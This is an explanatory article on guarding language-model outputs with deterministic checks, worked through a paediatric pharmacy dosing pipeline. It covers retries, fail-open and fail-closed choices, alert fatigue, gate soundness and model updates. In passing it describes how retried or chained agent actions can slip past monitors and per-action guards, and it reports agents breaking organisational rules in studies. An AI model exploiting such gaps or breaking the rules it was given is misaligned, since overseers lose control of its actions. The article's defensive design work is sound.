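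*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing AI agents, records both the requested and the reported model name for the reason in the first row. Even when the names match, the model's output may vary more on one service than on another. In Suzuki's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 varied its text on 31 of 70 requests through Anthropic's service but on only 2 through Amazon's, with the same version and settings. A pharmacy that runs its own model should also record the hardware, because 34 of 776 verdicts changed when Suzuki moved an otherwise repeatable system to a different type of GPU.

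The parser, comparison and gate are deterministic, so running them again on the frozen copy and the stored model answer must give the original verdict. If it doesn't, the result depended on something missing from the log. Asking a hosted model the same question again is different because the model may have changed, so *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, treats such a rerun as a new experiment.

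Replay systems reuse the model's recorded answers. The one in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each answer under a hash, a short code computed from the whole request, including the model's name, the messages and the output schema. It reuses an answer only when a new request has the same hash, so changing even one word of the prompt prevents reuse.

Stored answers also make it possible to test changes to the shadow without calling the model again. After fixing the parser, for example, the pharmacy could replay a month's prescriptions and count how many verdicts change.

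These records contain children's medical data. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) stores only hashes of its prompts and replies by default, which protects their contents. A hash can confirm that a saved copy of a text matches the original, but nobody can recover the text from the hash. To replay orders, the pharmacy has to keep the full records, with restricted access and a deletion date.

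## What should happen when the model and the check disagree?

Of the pharmacy's 50 disagreements, the model was wrong in 27 and the parser in 20. A disagreement shows that at least one answer, or the comparison between them, is wrong, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. Both answers can be wrong. For example, if a doctor writes "increase from 125 mg to 250 mg", the parser might return 125 while the model returns 200.

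A validator's rejection is uncertain in the same way, because its rules or data may be wrong. Every verdict falls into one of four cases.

| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | Correct release: 250 mg three times a day | False rejection: the same order, when the record wrongly gives the child's weight as 18 kg |
| Model wrong | False acceptance: 200 mg three times a day passes the limit rule | Error stopped: 250 mg four times a day |

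At the moment of a rejection, nobody knows which row the order belongs to, so the response has to be acceptable in both.

### Ways to respond to a rejection

A veto blocks the output without replacing it. This suits outputs that nobody urgently needs, such as the promotional message in Temporal's moderation recipe. But a veto also discards some correct answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes an AI agent that made one attempt at each of several hundred real software problems and solved 32.5% of them. When a language model scored the attempts and the system discarded those below 0.5, the solve rate fell to 25.1%, because some of the discarded attempts were correct. The screen might still be worth having if wrong fixes were harmful, but the solve rate doesn't measure that harm.

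Another response is to use the shadow's answer instead of the model's. This is safe only if the shadow is reliable in the cases where the two differ, whatever its overall accuracy. On the pharmacy's 50 disagreements, this policy would have queued at least 20 wrong orders. After the pharmacy fixed the parser's error on dose increases, the policy would still have queued at least two wrong orders in the remaining 32 disagreements. In some systems the more cautious answer is a good choice, as when a rover takes the lower of two speeds, but the lower of two doses is not reliably safer because it may leave an infection untreated.

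The stage can also query the model again, which helps if its answers vary and wrong ones rarely pass the check. It can fall back on something else, such as a simpler program or a safe default, if that is good enough for the task. Or it can send rejections that need interpretation to a person, if there are few enough for that person to read each one properly.

One pipeline can use several of these responses, depending on why the check rejected the output.

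| What happened | Response in the pharmacy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The order isn't valid JSON | Ask the model once more | The fault is in the format, and the other checks still apply to the new order |
| The model repeats the child's weight wrongly | Keep the value that code copied from the record, and log the difference | The record is the authority for this field |
| The model and the parser give different doses | Send the prescription to a pharmacist | Neither answer is reliable enough to use alone |
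| The daily total is over the limit | Send the prescription to a pharmacist | The doctor may have written the overdose |

In the last row, the model may have copied the prescription perfectly. If so, the pharmacist needs to call the doctor, and asking the model again could only produce an order the doctor did not write.

### When there is no verdict

Sometimes a check returns no result because it crashed, ran out of time or could not read its input. A system fails open if the model's output takes effect anyway, and fails closed if the gate holds it.

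The pharmacy stage handles missing results in two ways. An order can enter the queue only after the limit rule returns a pass, so a missing weight holds the order. In enforcing mode, the parser stops only the orders it disagrees with, so an order goes through when the parser has no answer.

The second choice would save pharmacists work. The parser can't read about 400 of the hospital's 2,000 daily prescriptions, and failing closed would send all of them to pharmacists, on top of the 80 or so disagreements. But prescriptions the parser can't read are probably harder for the model too, just as the ones that Amazon Pharmacy's MEDIC declined were harder for the competing system. The pharmacy could fail closed on unreadable prescriptions for high-risk drugs and have pharmacists read a sample of the other unreadable ones.

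A crash affects easy prescriptions as well as hard ones, but it is temporary. If the parser is down for three hours, about 250 prescriptions arrive, and failing closed sends them all to pharmacists. Failing open, with a model that is wrong 1% of the time, leaves only the limit rule to stop two or three wrong orders. The pharmacy could also hold orders that can wait until the parser restarts and send only the urgent ones to a pharmacist.

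Failing open also creates a way around the check, since anyone who can make it crash can get an output past it. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, describe a similar weakness in systems that skip the check when the model reports high confidence, because a model that always reported high confidence would never be checked. In their design, a fallback that engineers have certified separately takes over whenever the check does not admit an output. Failing closed is safe there because the fallback works by itself. In a pharmacy where the fallback is a pharmacist, failing closed leaves prescriptions unprocessed when no pharmacist is free.

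If the model fails to return an answer, the pipeline's response should depend on why the call failed. Temporal's recipe allows up to three attempts when the cause is temporary, such as a rate limit. It stops immediately when the error would recur every time, such as a request for a model that the provider has retired.

### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose the stage asks the model again after each rejection, and the attempts are independent. Each attempt has a probability p of being right and accepted and a probability q of being wrong and accepted. Otherwise the check rejects it, with probability 1 − p − q. A wrong order can get through on the first attempt, or on the second after one rejection, and so on:

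P(wrong order released) = q + (1 − p − q)q + (1 − p − q)²q + … = q / (p + q)

With p = 0.70 and q = 0.02, q/(p + q) is 0.02/0.72, or 2.8%. With p = 0.20 and q = 0.05, it is 0.05/0.25, or 20%.

The difference comes from the model's error rate. Suppose the check accepts every right order in both cases. In the first case, the model is wrong 30% of the time, and the check accepts 0.02/0.30, or 6.7%, of the wrong orders. In the second, the model is wrong 80% of the time, and the check accepts 0.05/0.80, or 6.3%, of them. The second check is slightly stricter, yet a released order is seven times as likely to be wrong because the model produces many more wrong orders for each right one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models to do mathematics, derives the same relationship, in which the wrong share of accepted answers falls as the model improves if the check's rate of false acceptance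 stays fixed.

Most systems limit the number of attempts. With a limit of N, the probabilities are

P(right order released) = p / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ]

P(wrong order released) = q / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ]

P(nothing released) = (1 − p − q)ᴺ

Iyengar proves the first of these, and the other two follow from the same reasoning.

| Model | Attempts allowed | Right order | Wrong order | Nothing released |
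|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.70, q = 0.02 | 1 | 70.0% | 2.0% | 28.0% |
| | 3 | 95.1% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| | No limit | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| p = 0.20, q = 0.05 | 1 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |
| | 3 | 46.2% | 11.6% | 42.2% |
| | No limit | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0% |

In this calculation, retrying doesn't make a released order more likely to be right. The share of released orders that are wrong is q/(p + q), regardless of the number of attempts. Allowing more attempts releases more orders, both right and wrong, and leaves less work for the pharmacist.

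Independence between tries is a strong assumption. A model at temperature zero may return the same order every time, and a smudged prescription is equally hard to read on each try. In one data set that Iyengar analysed, a small model solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

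Telling the model why the check rejected its order also breaks the assumption. Suppose the model writes "250 mg, four times" and the validator reports that 1,000 mg exceeds the 800 mg limit. The model might then write "200 mg, four times", which totals exactly 800 mg and passes, although both fields are now wrong. Feedback worked well in Blocksworld, where the validator had complete rules, but feedback from the limit rule can steer the model towards a different error that the rule does not cover.

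### Retrying against a statistical check

Some checks are themselves uncertain, such as a trained scorer or a test based on noisy measurements. Wan and colleagues consider a check that admits each bad candidate with probability 0.05. If a model submits only bad candidates and the errors are independent, the chance that the check admits at least one of k candidates is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for 10 candidates and 92% for 50. Varied candidates and repeated attempts are enough for this to happen, even if the model isn't trying to get past the check.

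These percentages assume that every candidate in the run is bad, whereas the formula q/(p + q) allows for good ones that would end the run early. They also assume that the check's errors are independent from one candidate to the next. If the check made the same error on every candidate, the chance would stay at 5%. If its errors never overlapped, the chance would be 50% after 10 candidates and 100% after 20.

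A sound deterministic validator rejects every order over the recorded limit, regardless of the number of retries, and gives the same result each time an identical order is resubmitted. But each new variation of the order is another chance for a wrong dose below the limit to pass.

Repeating a statistical check on the same candidate does not always help either. Iyengar compared a single call to a randomly chosen model judge with a majority vote of nine calls. On a set of mathematics problems, the vote raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The vote did help on a set of difficult science questions, where it raised the share of right final answers by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates per question.

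### Experiments on retrying

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) report the main experiments on this problem in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models write short programs until one passed the tests supplied with HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They then ran the accepted programs on a much larger set of tests, which they treated as the truth. One problem asked for the positive numbers in a list. A program that also cut off the decimals passed the original tests because those tests contained only whole numbers. They repeated the experiment with a second set of problems.

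Accepted programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some models, accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's single unchecked attempts, so no number of retries would have let these models match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. The original tests did not reject correct programs, so this limit came only from accepting wrong ones.

Stroebl and colleagues also tested a scoring rule that gave one point for a correct program and subtracted points for a wrong one. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even though the scoring ignored computing time. In a simplified mathematical version with a ten-point penalty, the best number of attempts was zero for almost every model.

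Late acceptances were also less reliable, because models solve easy problems in the first few attempts and the problems that remain are mostly hard. In the paper's simplified version, 58% of problems are easy for Llama 3.1 8B. It gets 87% of its attempts right on easy problems and 13% on hard ones, and the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. With these values, 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% on the second and 58% on the third. The pharmacy should therefore log how many attempts an order took, and treat one that passed on the third as doubtful.

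By the same reasoning, if a wrong release does c times as much harm as a right one does good, an attempt is worthwhile only when p is greater than c × q. With p = 0.70 and q = 0.02, c must be below 35. A wrong dose for a child surely does more than 35 times as much harm as a right order does good by saving a minute of typing. This calculation assumes the fallback is free of errors, but pharmacists mistype orders too, so the pharmacy would have to compare the model's wrong releases with the pharmacists' errors.

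The models in these experiments are now old. Iyengar analysed the same programs again and found that the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is consistent with the earlier result because the two papers measured different things. For example, if a weak model were right 10% of the time and a strong model 90% (both figures are invented), these acceptance rates would mean that wrong programs made up about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs and 3% of the strong model's. A better model's accepted programs are more often right, but the same tests catch a smaller share of its errors.

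Iyengar also ran 80,403 programs from a separate programming contest and found the same ordering among three models. Neither paper makes this comparison for a model released after 2024, so the percentages should not be applied to current models.

### How many alarms a reviewer gets

Sending all rejections to a person works only if that person has time to read them. Suppose 1% of 10,000 orders are wrong, and a check catches 90% of the wrong orders and flags 2% of the right ones.

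| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right orders | 9,702 | 198 | 9,900 |
| Wrong orders | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 9,712 | 288 | 10,000 |

The check raises 288 alarms, and 90 of them (31%) are true. At 2,000 orders a day, pharmacists would get about 58 alarms. If each took three minutes, they would spend nearly three hours a day on alarms, including about two hours on correct orders.

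If the model made fewer errors, a smaller share of the alarms would be true. If only 0.1% of orders were wrong, the check would raise about nine true alarms and 200 false ones, so a pharmacist would find an error in about one alarm in 23. Reducing false alarms raises that share more than catching the last few errors does. In the original example, flagging 1% of correct orders instead of 2% would raise it from 31% to 48%, while catching every wrong order would raise it only to 34%.

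*Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing*, a systematic review, describes alert fatigue as a signal detection problem. A more sensitive system usually also raises more false alerts, and clinicians stop responding to them.

### Override rates in hospitals

Hospitals have long used automatic prescription alerts, most of which doctors can dismiss. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. For dose alerts, the range was 82% to 96.8%.

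Reviewers who checked dose overrides against guidelines and patients' records judged between 43.9% and 88.8% of them appropriate, depending on the study. Common reasons were that the patient had tolerated the dose before or that the benefit outweighed the risk. But in the study with the lowest figure, which covered intensive care, clinicians overrode 96.8% of dose alerts, so more than half of all the dose alerts ended in an override that reviewers judged inappropriate.

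*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4,446,730 alerts in two Saudi hospitals, with 323 for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Clinicians overrode 95% of the alerts, and for 37.7% nobody recorded a reason. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, the system raised alerts on 10.5% of orders, and reviewers found only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts was probably higher.

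These figures are only a rough guide for the pharmacy. The doctors got alerts about possible problems with their own decisions in the middle of other work, while the pharmacist would be reviewing a program's order as part of the job. But a pharmacist who finds that two alarms in three are false could also start approving held orders without reading them closely.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

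One remedy is to show fewer alerts. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (2024), Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues report a trial with 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched in random order to a system that warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the number of high-risk combinations given fell by 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Five of the units already used drug-combination alerts, so the result probably combines the effect of removing alerts in those units with that of introducing them in the others.

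Alerts can improve prescribing even when clinicians override many of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 reported better prescribing. Dose-range checks showed a benefit in six of the seven studies where their effect could be separated. However, most of the 69 studies did not meet the review's quality criteria, and only 8 of the 13 randomised trials found a benefit.

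Other researchers made an alert harder to dismiss. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, describes a trial of a "nearly hard stop" for doctors who ordered warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a particular antibiotic. Doctors did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had received a needed drug late, though none were harmed. According to Bell and colleagues, the alert also led doctors to stop warfarin by mistake.

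The model cannot override the pharmacy's gate, but a pharmacist on duty should be able to quickly release a held order after reading the prescription and entering a reason. An order released this way may exceed the recorded limit, so the log should mark the release as the pharmacist's decision, and any claim about what the validator guarantees should exclude such orders.

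## What does the check guarantee when the model changes?

If the pharmacy's provider replaces the model, the limit rule still keeps every order over the recorded limit out of the queue, except those a pharmacist releases by hand. The pharmacy can know this without studying the new model. In general, every output that takes effect satisfies the specification, whichever model produced it, if five conditions hold.

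- The check is sound.
- The data it reads are true.
- There is no bypass.
- The object that takes effect is the one the check accepted.
- The fallback is safe, meaning that whatever it puts into effect also satisfies the specification.

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, a preprint about engineering work, writes the core of this guarantee as an implication. For every valid input i and every output o,

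accept(i, o) ⇒ S(i, o)

where S(i, o) means that the output satisfies the written specification for that input. The model's reliability does not appear in the formula. A sound check may reject many right outputs, which costs time but does not break the implication.

A statistical check gives a weaker guarantee. It limits how often accepted outputs break the specification, but only for the model version that reviewers tested. Tan therefore requires reviewers to measure that rate again after any material change to the model.

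Writing the limit into the model's instructions also gives no guarantee. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which they could break an organisation's rules. Adding the rules to the prompt reduced violations from 286 of 300 risky cases to 122. GPT-5.4 nano still broke the rules in 51 of its 60 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 15 of 60. The prompts left out some facts the models needed to apply the rules. Fuller prompts might have worked better, but the effect would still depend on the model.

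### What breaks without each condition

An unsound validator can work for years and then fail when the model changes. Suppose the pharmacy's validator ignores the unit of the dose, because the old model always wrote milligrams. The new version writes one order as 0.5 g three times a day. The validator multiplies 0.5 by 3, compares 1.5 with the limit of 800 and accepts an order for 1,500 mg. An attempt to prove the validator sound would have exposed this fault even with the old model, because a proof has to cover every order any model could write.

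The second condition fails if the child's weight is wrong, and can also fail if the model supplies data to its own check. In *ActGov* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, a language model turns unstructured text into a record, and verified rules use the record to determine whether an action may run. The rules are deterministic, but a new model might fill in the record differently. If the pharmacy's model labelled prescriptions as routine or emergency, and emergencies had a higher limit, a version that applied the emergency label more often would raise the limit for some children. The model can safely supply information that only makes the check stricter, such as a request for a pharmacist's review.

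If some orders can bypass the gate, safety depends on the model again. Suppose 2% of the model's orders go through an old tool for urgent cases that skips the gate, and 5% of those exceed the limit. Then 0.1% of all orders enter the queue over the limit, or two a day if there are 2,000 prescriptions a day. A model that exceeded the limit more often would raise that number.

The fourth condition fails if something changes the order after the check. For example, the validator accepts 250 mg three times a day, and another program then rounds the dose up to a 300 mg tablet, bringing the child's daily total to 900 mg. The pharmacy should do any rounding before the check. The gate can also sign a hash of the order it accepted, and the queue can reject any order that doesn't match a signed hash. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (2026) uses this method for program modules. Its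 gate verifies a signature that covers the module's hash, and the software that runs the modules can't bypass the gate.

Even with a good check, an unsafe fallback can cause harm. If the pharmacy's system queued the standard adult dose whenever the check rejected an order, every rejection could cause an overdose. Sending rejected orders to a pharmacist is better, but pharmacists can mistype, so the limit rule should check the orders they type too.

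### Why the whole set of permitted actions must be safe

The dose limit is simple to apply because the validator reads the child's weight from the record, but a rover's gate has to estimate the distance to an obstacle from noisy sensors. Wan and colleagues analyse this harder case in their draft preprint of September 2026, which models a physical system under repeated control.

At each step, the gate calculates a set of permitted actions from the sensor readings. If the model proposes an action in the set, the action runs. Otherwise, a separately certified fallback takes control. In the paper, an action is viable if it keeps the machine within its limits and leaves the fallback able to take over afterwards.

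The rover in the earlier braking example needs v²/2 metres to stop from a speed of v. Its sensors indicate that an obstacle is 2 metres away, so the gate permits speeds up to 2 metres per second. The obstacle is really 1 metre away, so only speeds up to about 1.4 metres per second are safe. A model that always proposes 1 metre per second would never reveal the error. If its replacement proposes the highest permitted speed, the rover will hit the obstacle.

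The gate must therefore certify the whole set instead of testing proposals one at a time. Repeated proposals to a statistical check give a bad proposal more chances to pass, and a new model may choose permitted actions that the old one never chose. By the first theorem, for the worst possible model, the probability that a nonviable action runs equals the probability that the permitted set contains at least one. The proof has two parts.

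1. A proposal runs only if it is in the permitted set. If an action that isn't viable runs, the set must have contained it, so no model can do worse than the set allows.
2. Whenever the set contains such an action, some model could choose it. To cover every case, the proof allows an imaginary model that knows the machine's true state and can see the set.

Over a whole run, the paper bounds the probability that the machine breaks its safety limits:

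P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σₜ εₜ + η

- Γ is the probability that, at any step of the run, the true state lies outside the range of states the gate considers possible. In the rover example, the obstacle was closer than the gate thought.
- εₜ is the probability that, at step t, the gate permits an action that isn't viable for every state in that range. The sum adds these probabilities over all steps.
- η is the probability that the engineers' safety case, which they make in advance, doesn't hold. For example, the brakes might be weaker than they assumed.

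If none of these failures occurs, either every action that runs is viable or the fallback takes over in a situation it can handle. A violation therefore requires at least one of the failures, so its probability is at most the sum of their probabilities. None of these probabilities depends on which model is in use, so the bound holds even if someone replaces the model during a run.

Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, Γ is 0.1%, η is 0.05% and each εₜ is 0.01%. The bound is 0.1% + 10% + 0.05% = 10.15%, and nearly all of it comes from the gate's small per-step errors. If every εₜ is zero, the bound falls to 0.15%.

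Deterministic code can make εₜ zero by permitting only actions that are viable for every state in the range. If the obstacle is between 1.5 and 2.5 metres away, the code calculates the top speed for 1.5 metres, about 1.7 metres per second. The calculation involves no random sampling, so if the engineers prove it correct once, it is correct at every step. Code that used the middle of the range would also be deterministic, but it would permit 2 metres per second every time, which is too fast if the obstacle is at 1.5 metres.

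Estimating Γ is harder. If a machine has 13 measured quantities, each with its own 95% range and independent errors, the probability that all 13 ranges are right is 0.95¹³, or about 51%. The estimate must also hold for any model. If engineers estimated Γ only from runs with one model, it might not hold for a replacement that drives the machine into states those runs didn't cover.

The draft contains no experiments and assumes a single gate. It also takes the set of viable actions and the safety case as given, though producing them is much of the engineering work. The full bound does not apply directly to the pharmacy, because a prescription isn't a step in a controlled motion. The first theorem's lesson does apply, because the limit rule must be right for every order a model could write.

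### A weight with no unit

Suppose a child's record gives the weight as 44 with no unit. If the unit is kilograms, the daily limit is 44 kg × 40 mg/kg = 1,760 mg. If it is pounds, the child weighs about 20 kg and the limit is about 800 mg. The doctor has prescribed 500 mg three times a day. That total of 1,500 mg is safe if the weight is in kilograms and a serious overdose if it is in pounds.

Wan and colleagues prove in their second theorem that no gate can handle both cases well without more information:

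α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the probability that the gate permits an unsafe order if the weight is in pounds, and β is the probability that it blocks the order if the weight is in kilograms and the order is safe. δ is the largest difference between the two cases in the probability of any possible observation, so it measures how well the evidence separates them.

If the gate sees only the number 44, the evidence is the same in both cases, so δ is zero. A gate that always permits the order has an α of 1, one that always blocks it has a β of 1, and one that permits it half the time has 0.5 for each. A better model doesn't help if it receives the same record.

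More evidence helps. Suppose the record also shows whether the child is under eight, which is true for 90% of children whose weight is in pounds and 10% of those whose weight is in kilograms. δ is then 0.8, so α and β must add up to at least 0.2. A gate that permits the order only for children aged eight or over reaches this minimum, with α and β both at 0.1, but it would still permit an overdose for one in ten children weighed in pounds.

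The pharmacy has better options than guessing.

- It can permit only orders that are within the limit in both cases. An order for 250 mg three times a day would pass, although it may be too little for a child who weighs 44 kg.
- It can obtain the unit by asking the ward or weighing the child again. It can also prevent the problem by making the record system refuse a weight without a unit.
- It can fall back and send the prescription to a pharmacist.

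### What a new version can still change

The guarantee does not limit how often the model is wrong, so a new version may produce more rejections and more work for pharmacists, or more errors that the specification doesn't cover.

Rejections can rise most suddenly when a new model changes its output format. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave several Claude models 25 programming prompts and checked the answers by hand. Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped some outputs in an extra layer of metadata, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered a prompt in JavaScript instead of Python. The test was small, but it shows how an update could affect the pharmacy. If a new version wrapped every order this way, the format check would reject all 2,000 orders a day. No child would get an overdose from the model, but pharmacists would have to type every order.

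A new version can also fail on cases that the old one got right, even if its average score is higher. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models. Depending on the pair, the old version solved 43 to 125 of the HumanEval programming problems, and the new version failed 10 to 17 of those.

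The problem may be smaller for newer models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured such losses in models that judge search results. Under one prompt, the rate was 2.3% for the change from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. A second prompt produced much higher rates for nearly all the model families in the study, so the pharmacy should test an update with its own prompt.

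The check accepts errors that its specification doesn't cover, so they are harder to notice. In this invented comparison, the only check is a limit rule, which rejects no correct orders. The new model version makes fewer errors, but more wrong orders reach the queue.

| Per 10,000 orders | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders written | 100 | 70 |
| Over the limit, so rejected | 60 | 10 |
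| Within the limit, so queued | 40 | 60 |
| Share of wrong orders accepted | 40% | 86% |

A dashboard that counted only rejections would show a large improvement.

In the programming experiments, Iyengar found that ranking 17 models by accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by the share of their wrong programs that the tests accepted. Iyengar therefore advises remeasuring a verifier's error rates whenever the generator changes. The pharmacy has to do this with wrong orders from the new model, since old ones would only show how well the check caught the old model's errors.

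The remedy depends on the kind of check. Iyengar also tested 19 trained scorers on wrong answers from a stronger and a weaker model. With fixed thresholds, 16 of them passed the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's. Adjusting the thresholds so that 90% of each model's right answers passed reduced that number to 9. The limit rule has no threshold to adjust. If it misses too many of the new model's errors, the pharmacy should either use another check, such as the parser, or keep the old model.

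An update can also determine whether the stage is better than having pharmacists type every order. Tan derives the difference in the share of right orders:

gain = share of orders accepted × (pharmacists' error rate on those orders − share of accepted orders that are wrong)

This assumes that the check is sound and that pharmacists handle rejected orders as well as they would without the model. If pharmacists would mistype 0.5% of the accepted orders in the table, they would make about 50 errors, which is more than the old version's 40 but fewer than the new version's 60. The pharmacy has to measure the pharmacists' error rate on the accepted orders specifically, because those orders may be easier than average.

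### Testing a new model version

The pharmacy can test an update in the following steps.

1. Keep the old version available, and change nothing else. If the prompt or rules change at the same time, nobody can tell which change caused a new error. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) also recommends fixing the model's identifier.
2. Replay a fixed set of prescriptions for which a pharmacist has confirmed the right order. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact set that covers the main tasks and past failures. The pharmacy should run each prescription several times, because the output varies.
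3. Compare fields and verdicts instead of wording.
4. Count the results separately for each kind of rejection, each field and each group of high-risk drugs. An overall improvement could hide a new error that affects only one drug.
5. Collect the new version's wrong orders and measure what share of them the checks accept. A pharmacist should read every case that the old version got right and the new one got wrong.
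6. Confirm that every test ran. *RTP-LLM* (2026), which describes Alibaba's software for serving models, treats errors in a comparison as failures and also checks for missing results. Otherwise, a test that crashed on the hardest prescriptions could appear to pass.
7. Compare the results with limits set before the test. If the new version meets them, run it on copied traffic, then on a small share of real prescriptions, and go back to the old version if errors or rejections rise too far.

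A provider may change a model without announcing it, so the pharmacy should also run a few of these prescriptions every day. In experiments by Chishti and colleagues, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. Random variation could explain a single failure, so the pharmacy should repeat the test before concluding that the provider changed the model.

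### Testing a change to the rules

Updating a rule changes the specification, so the check then guarantees something different. If new medical advice lowers the drug's limit from 40 to 30 mg per kilogram per day, the 20 kg child's daily maximum falls from 800 mg to 600 mg.

1. Someone with clinical authority approves the written rule, and the pharmacy gives it a new version number and a starting date.
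2. Engineers check again that the code is sound. For the 20 kg child, a total of 600 mg should pass and 601 mg should fail. A missing weight or an unknown unit should also fail.
3. They find everything else that uses the old limit, such as the model's instructions and the screens pharmacists use. Tan requires engineers to evaluate again every gate that depends on a changed specification.
4. They replay stored model outputs through the old and new rules, and a pharmacist reads the orders whose verdicts differ. The correct order for 250 mg three times a day would now fail, because the doctor prescribed 750 mg.
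5. The pharmacy tells doctors about the change and estimates how many more orders pharmacists will have to handle.
6. At the starting time, every copy of the gate switches to the new rule. The gate then checks the orders that are still in the queue, because they passed under the old limit.

Restoring the previous version is often the safest response to a faulty model update, but it may be dangerous after a rule update. If the new rule's code crashes, restoring the old limit would let through orders that the pharmacy now considers unsafe. The pharmacy should hold the affected orders or send them to a pharmacist until the new rule works.

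### Why approving each action is not enough

A series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden result. The pharmacy's gate adds each new order to those in the queue, so two copies of the same order cannot both pass. Suppose the child has received two doses of 250 mg today and a model cancels the rest of the order. Cancelling is permitted, and it leaves the queue empty. The model then submits a new order for 250 mg three times a day, starting today. The gate counts only the 750 mg in the queue and accepts the order, but the child would receive 500 + 750 = 1,250 mg in one day.

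The gate has to track the quantity that the limit actually restricts. For simplicity, suppose the limit applies to each calendar day. The rule should then be

milligrams given today + milligrams still due today ≤ 800

If the rule holds at the start of the day and the gate blocks every action that would break it, the rule still holds after any number of actions. After the cancellation, the child has had 500 mg, so the gate would reject the new order but could accept one more 250 mg dose. For the same reason, Wan and colleagues require each permitted action to leave the fallback able to take over.

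*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) argues that current guards usually apply rules to each action without considering how earlier actions have changed the system. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested an agent whose actions each passed a separate check. In 22 of 60 runs, the actions together broke a rule about what the user had agreed to share. A guard that tracked the combined effect prevented all these violations.

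Some rules cannot be fully checked even with a complete record of one run. Suppose a user lets a scheduling assistant share when she is free but not why she is busy. The assistant could still reveal the reason for an appointment by letting that reason affect which free times it offers. Each offer looks harmless, and the leak is visible only by comparing two runs with the same free times and different reasons. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this kind. In a separate audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided every kind of violation they tested, but that result does not show how its successor will behave.

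Separate gates can fail in the same way as separate approvals. If the hospital's wards have medicine cabinets with their own gate, the pharmacy's gate and the ward's gate could each approve 750 mg for the same child on the same day. Both gates need to read and update one shared record of the doses the child has received and is still due to receive.

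## When do the model and the check fail together?

A wrong order enters the pharmacy's queue only if the model writes it and the check lets it through:

P(both fail) = P(model wrong) × P(check misses the error, given that the model is wrong)

If the model errs on 1% of prescriptions and the check misses 1% of those errors, one prescription in 10,000 ends in a wrong order. At 2,000 prescriptions a day, that is one wrong order every five days. If the check can't detect half of the model's errors, the rate is about 1 in 200, or ten a day.

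We can't simply use a check's average miss rate in this formula. As Popov and Strigini (2010) explain in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, a check runs on the outputs of one particular program, so the share of errors it catches depends on which errors that program makes.

Suppose 90% of prescriptions use plain wording and 10% use unusual wording. The parser catches every wrong order on the plain ones and none on the unusual ones, so engineers who plant one error in each prescription will measure a miss rate of 10%. But the model also errs more often on unusual wording. It gets 8.2% of those prescriptions wrong and 0.2% of the plain ones, which is 1% overall. Multiplying the averages gives a rate of uncaught errors of 1% × 10% = 0.1%. The true rate is 10% × 8.2% = 0.82%, about eight times as high.

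Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence*, gives the general formula, which comes from Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that each component fails on a given input. The covariance is positive if both tend to be high on the same inputs. In the example it is 0.72%, the difference between 0.1% and 0.82%. If the check were most reliable on the inputs where the model is most likely to fail, the covariance could be negative, and both would fail together less often than the product of their average failure rates.

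### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known evidence on shared failures comes from N-version programming, in which people separately write several versions of a program and the system takes the majority answer. People who calculated its benefit often assumed the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

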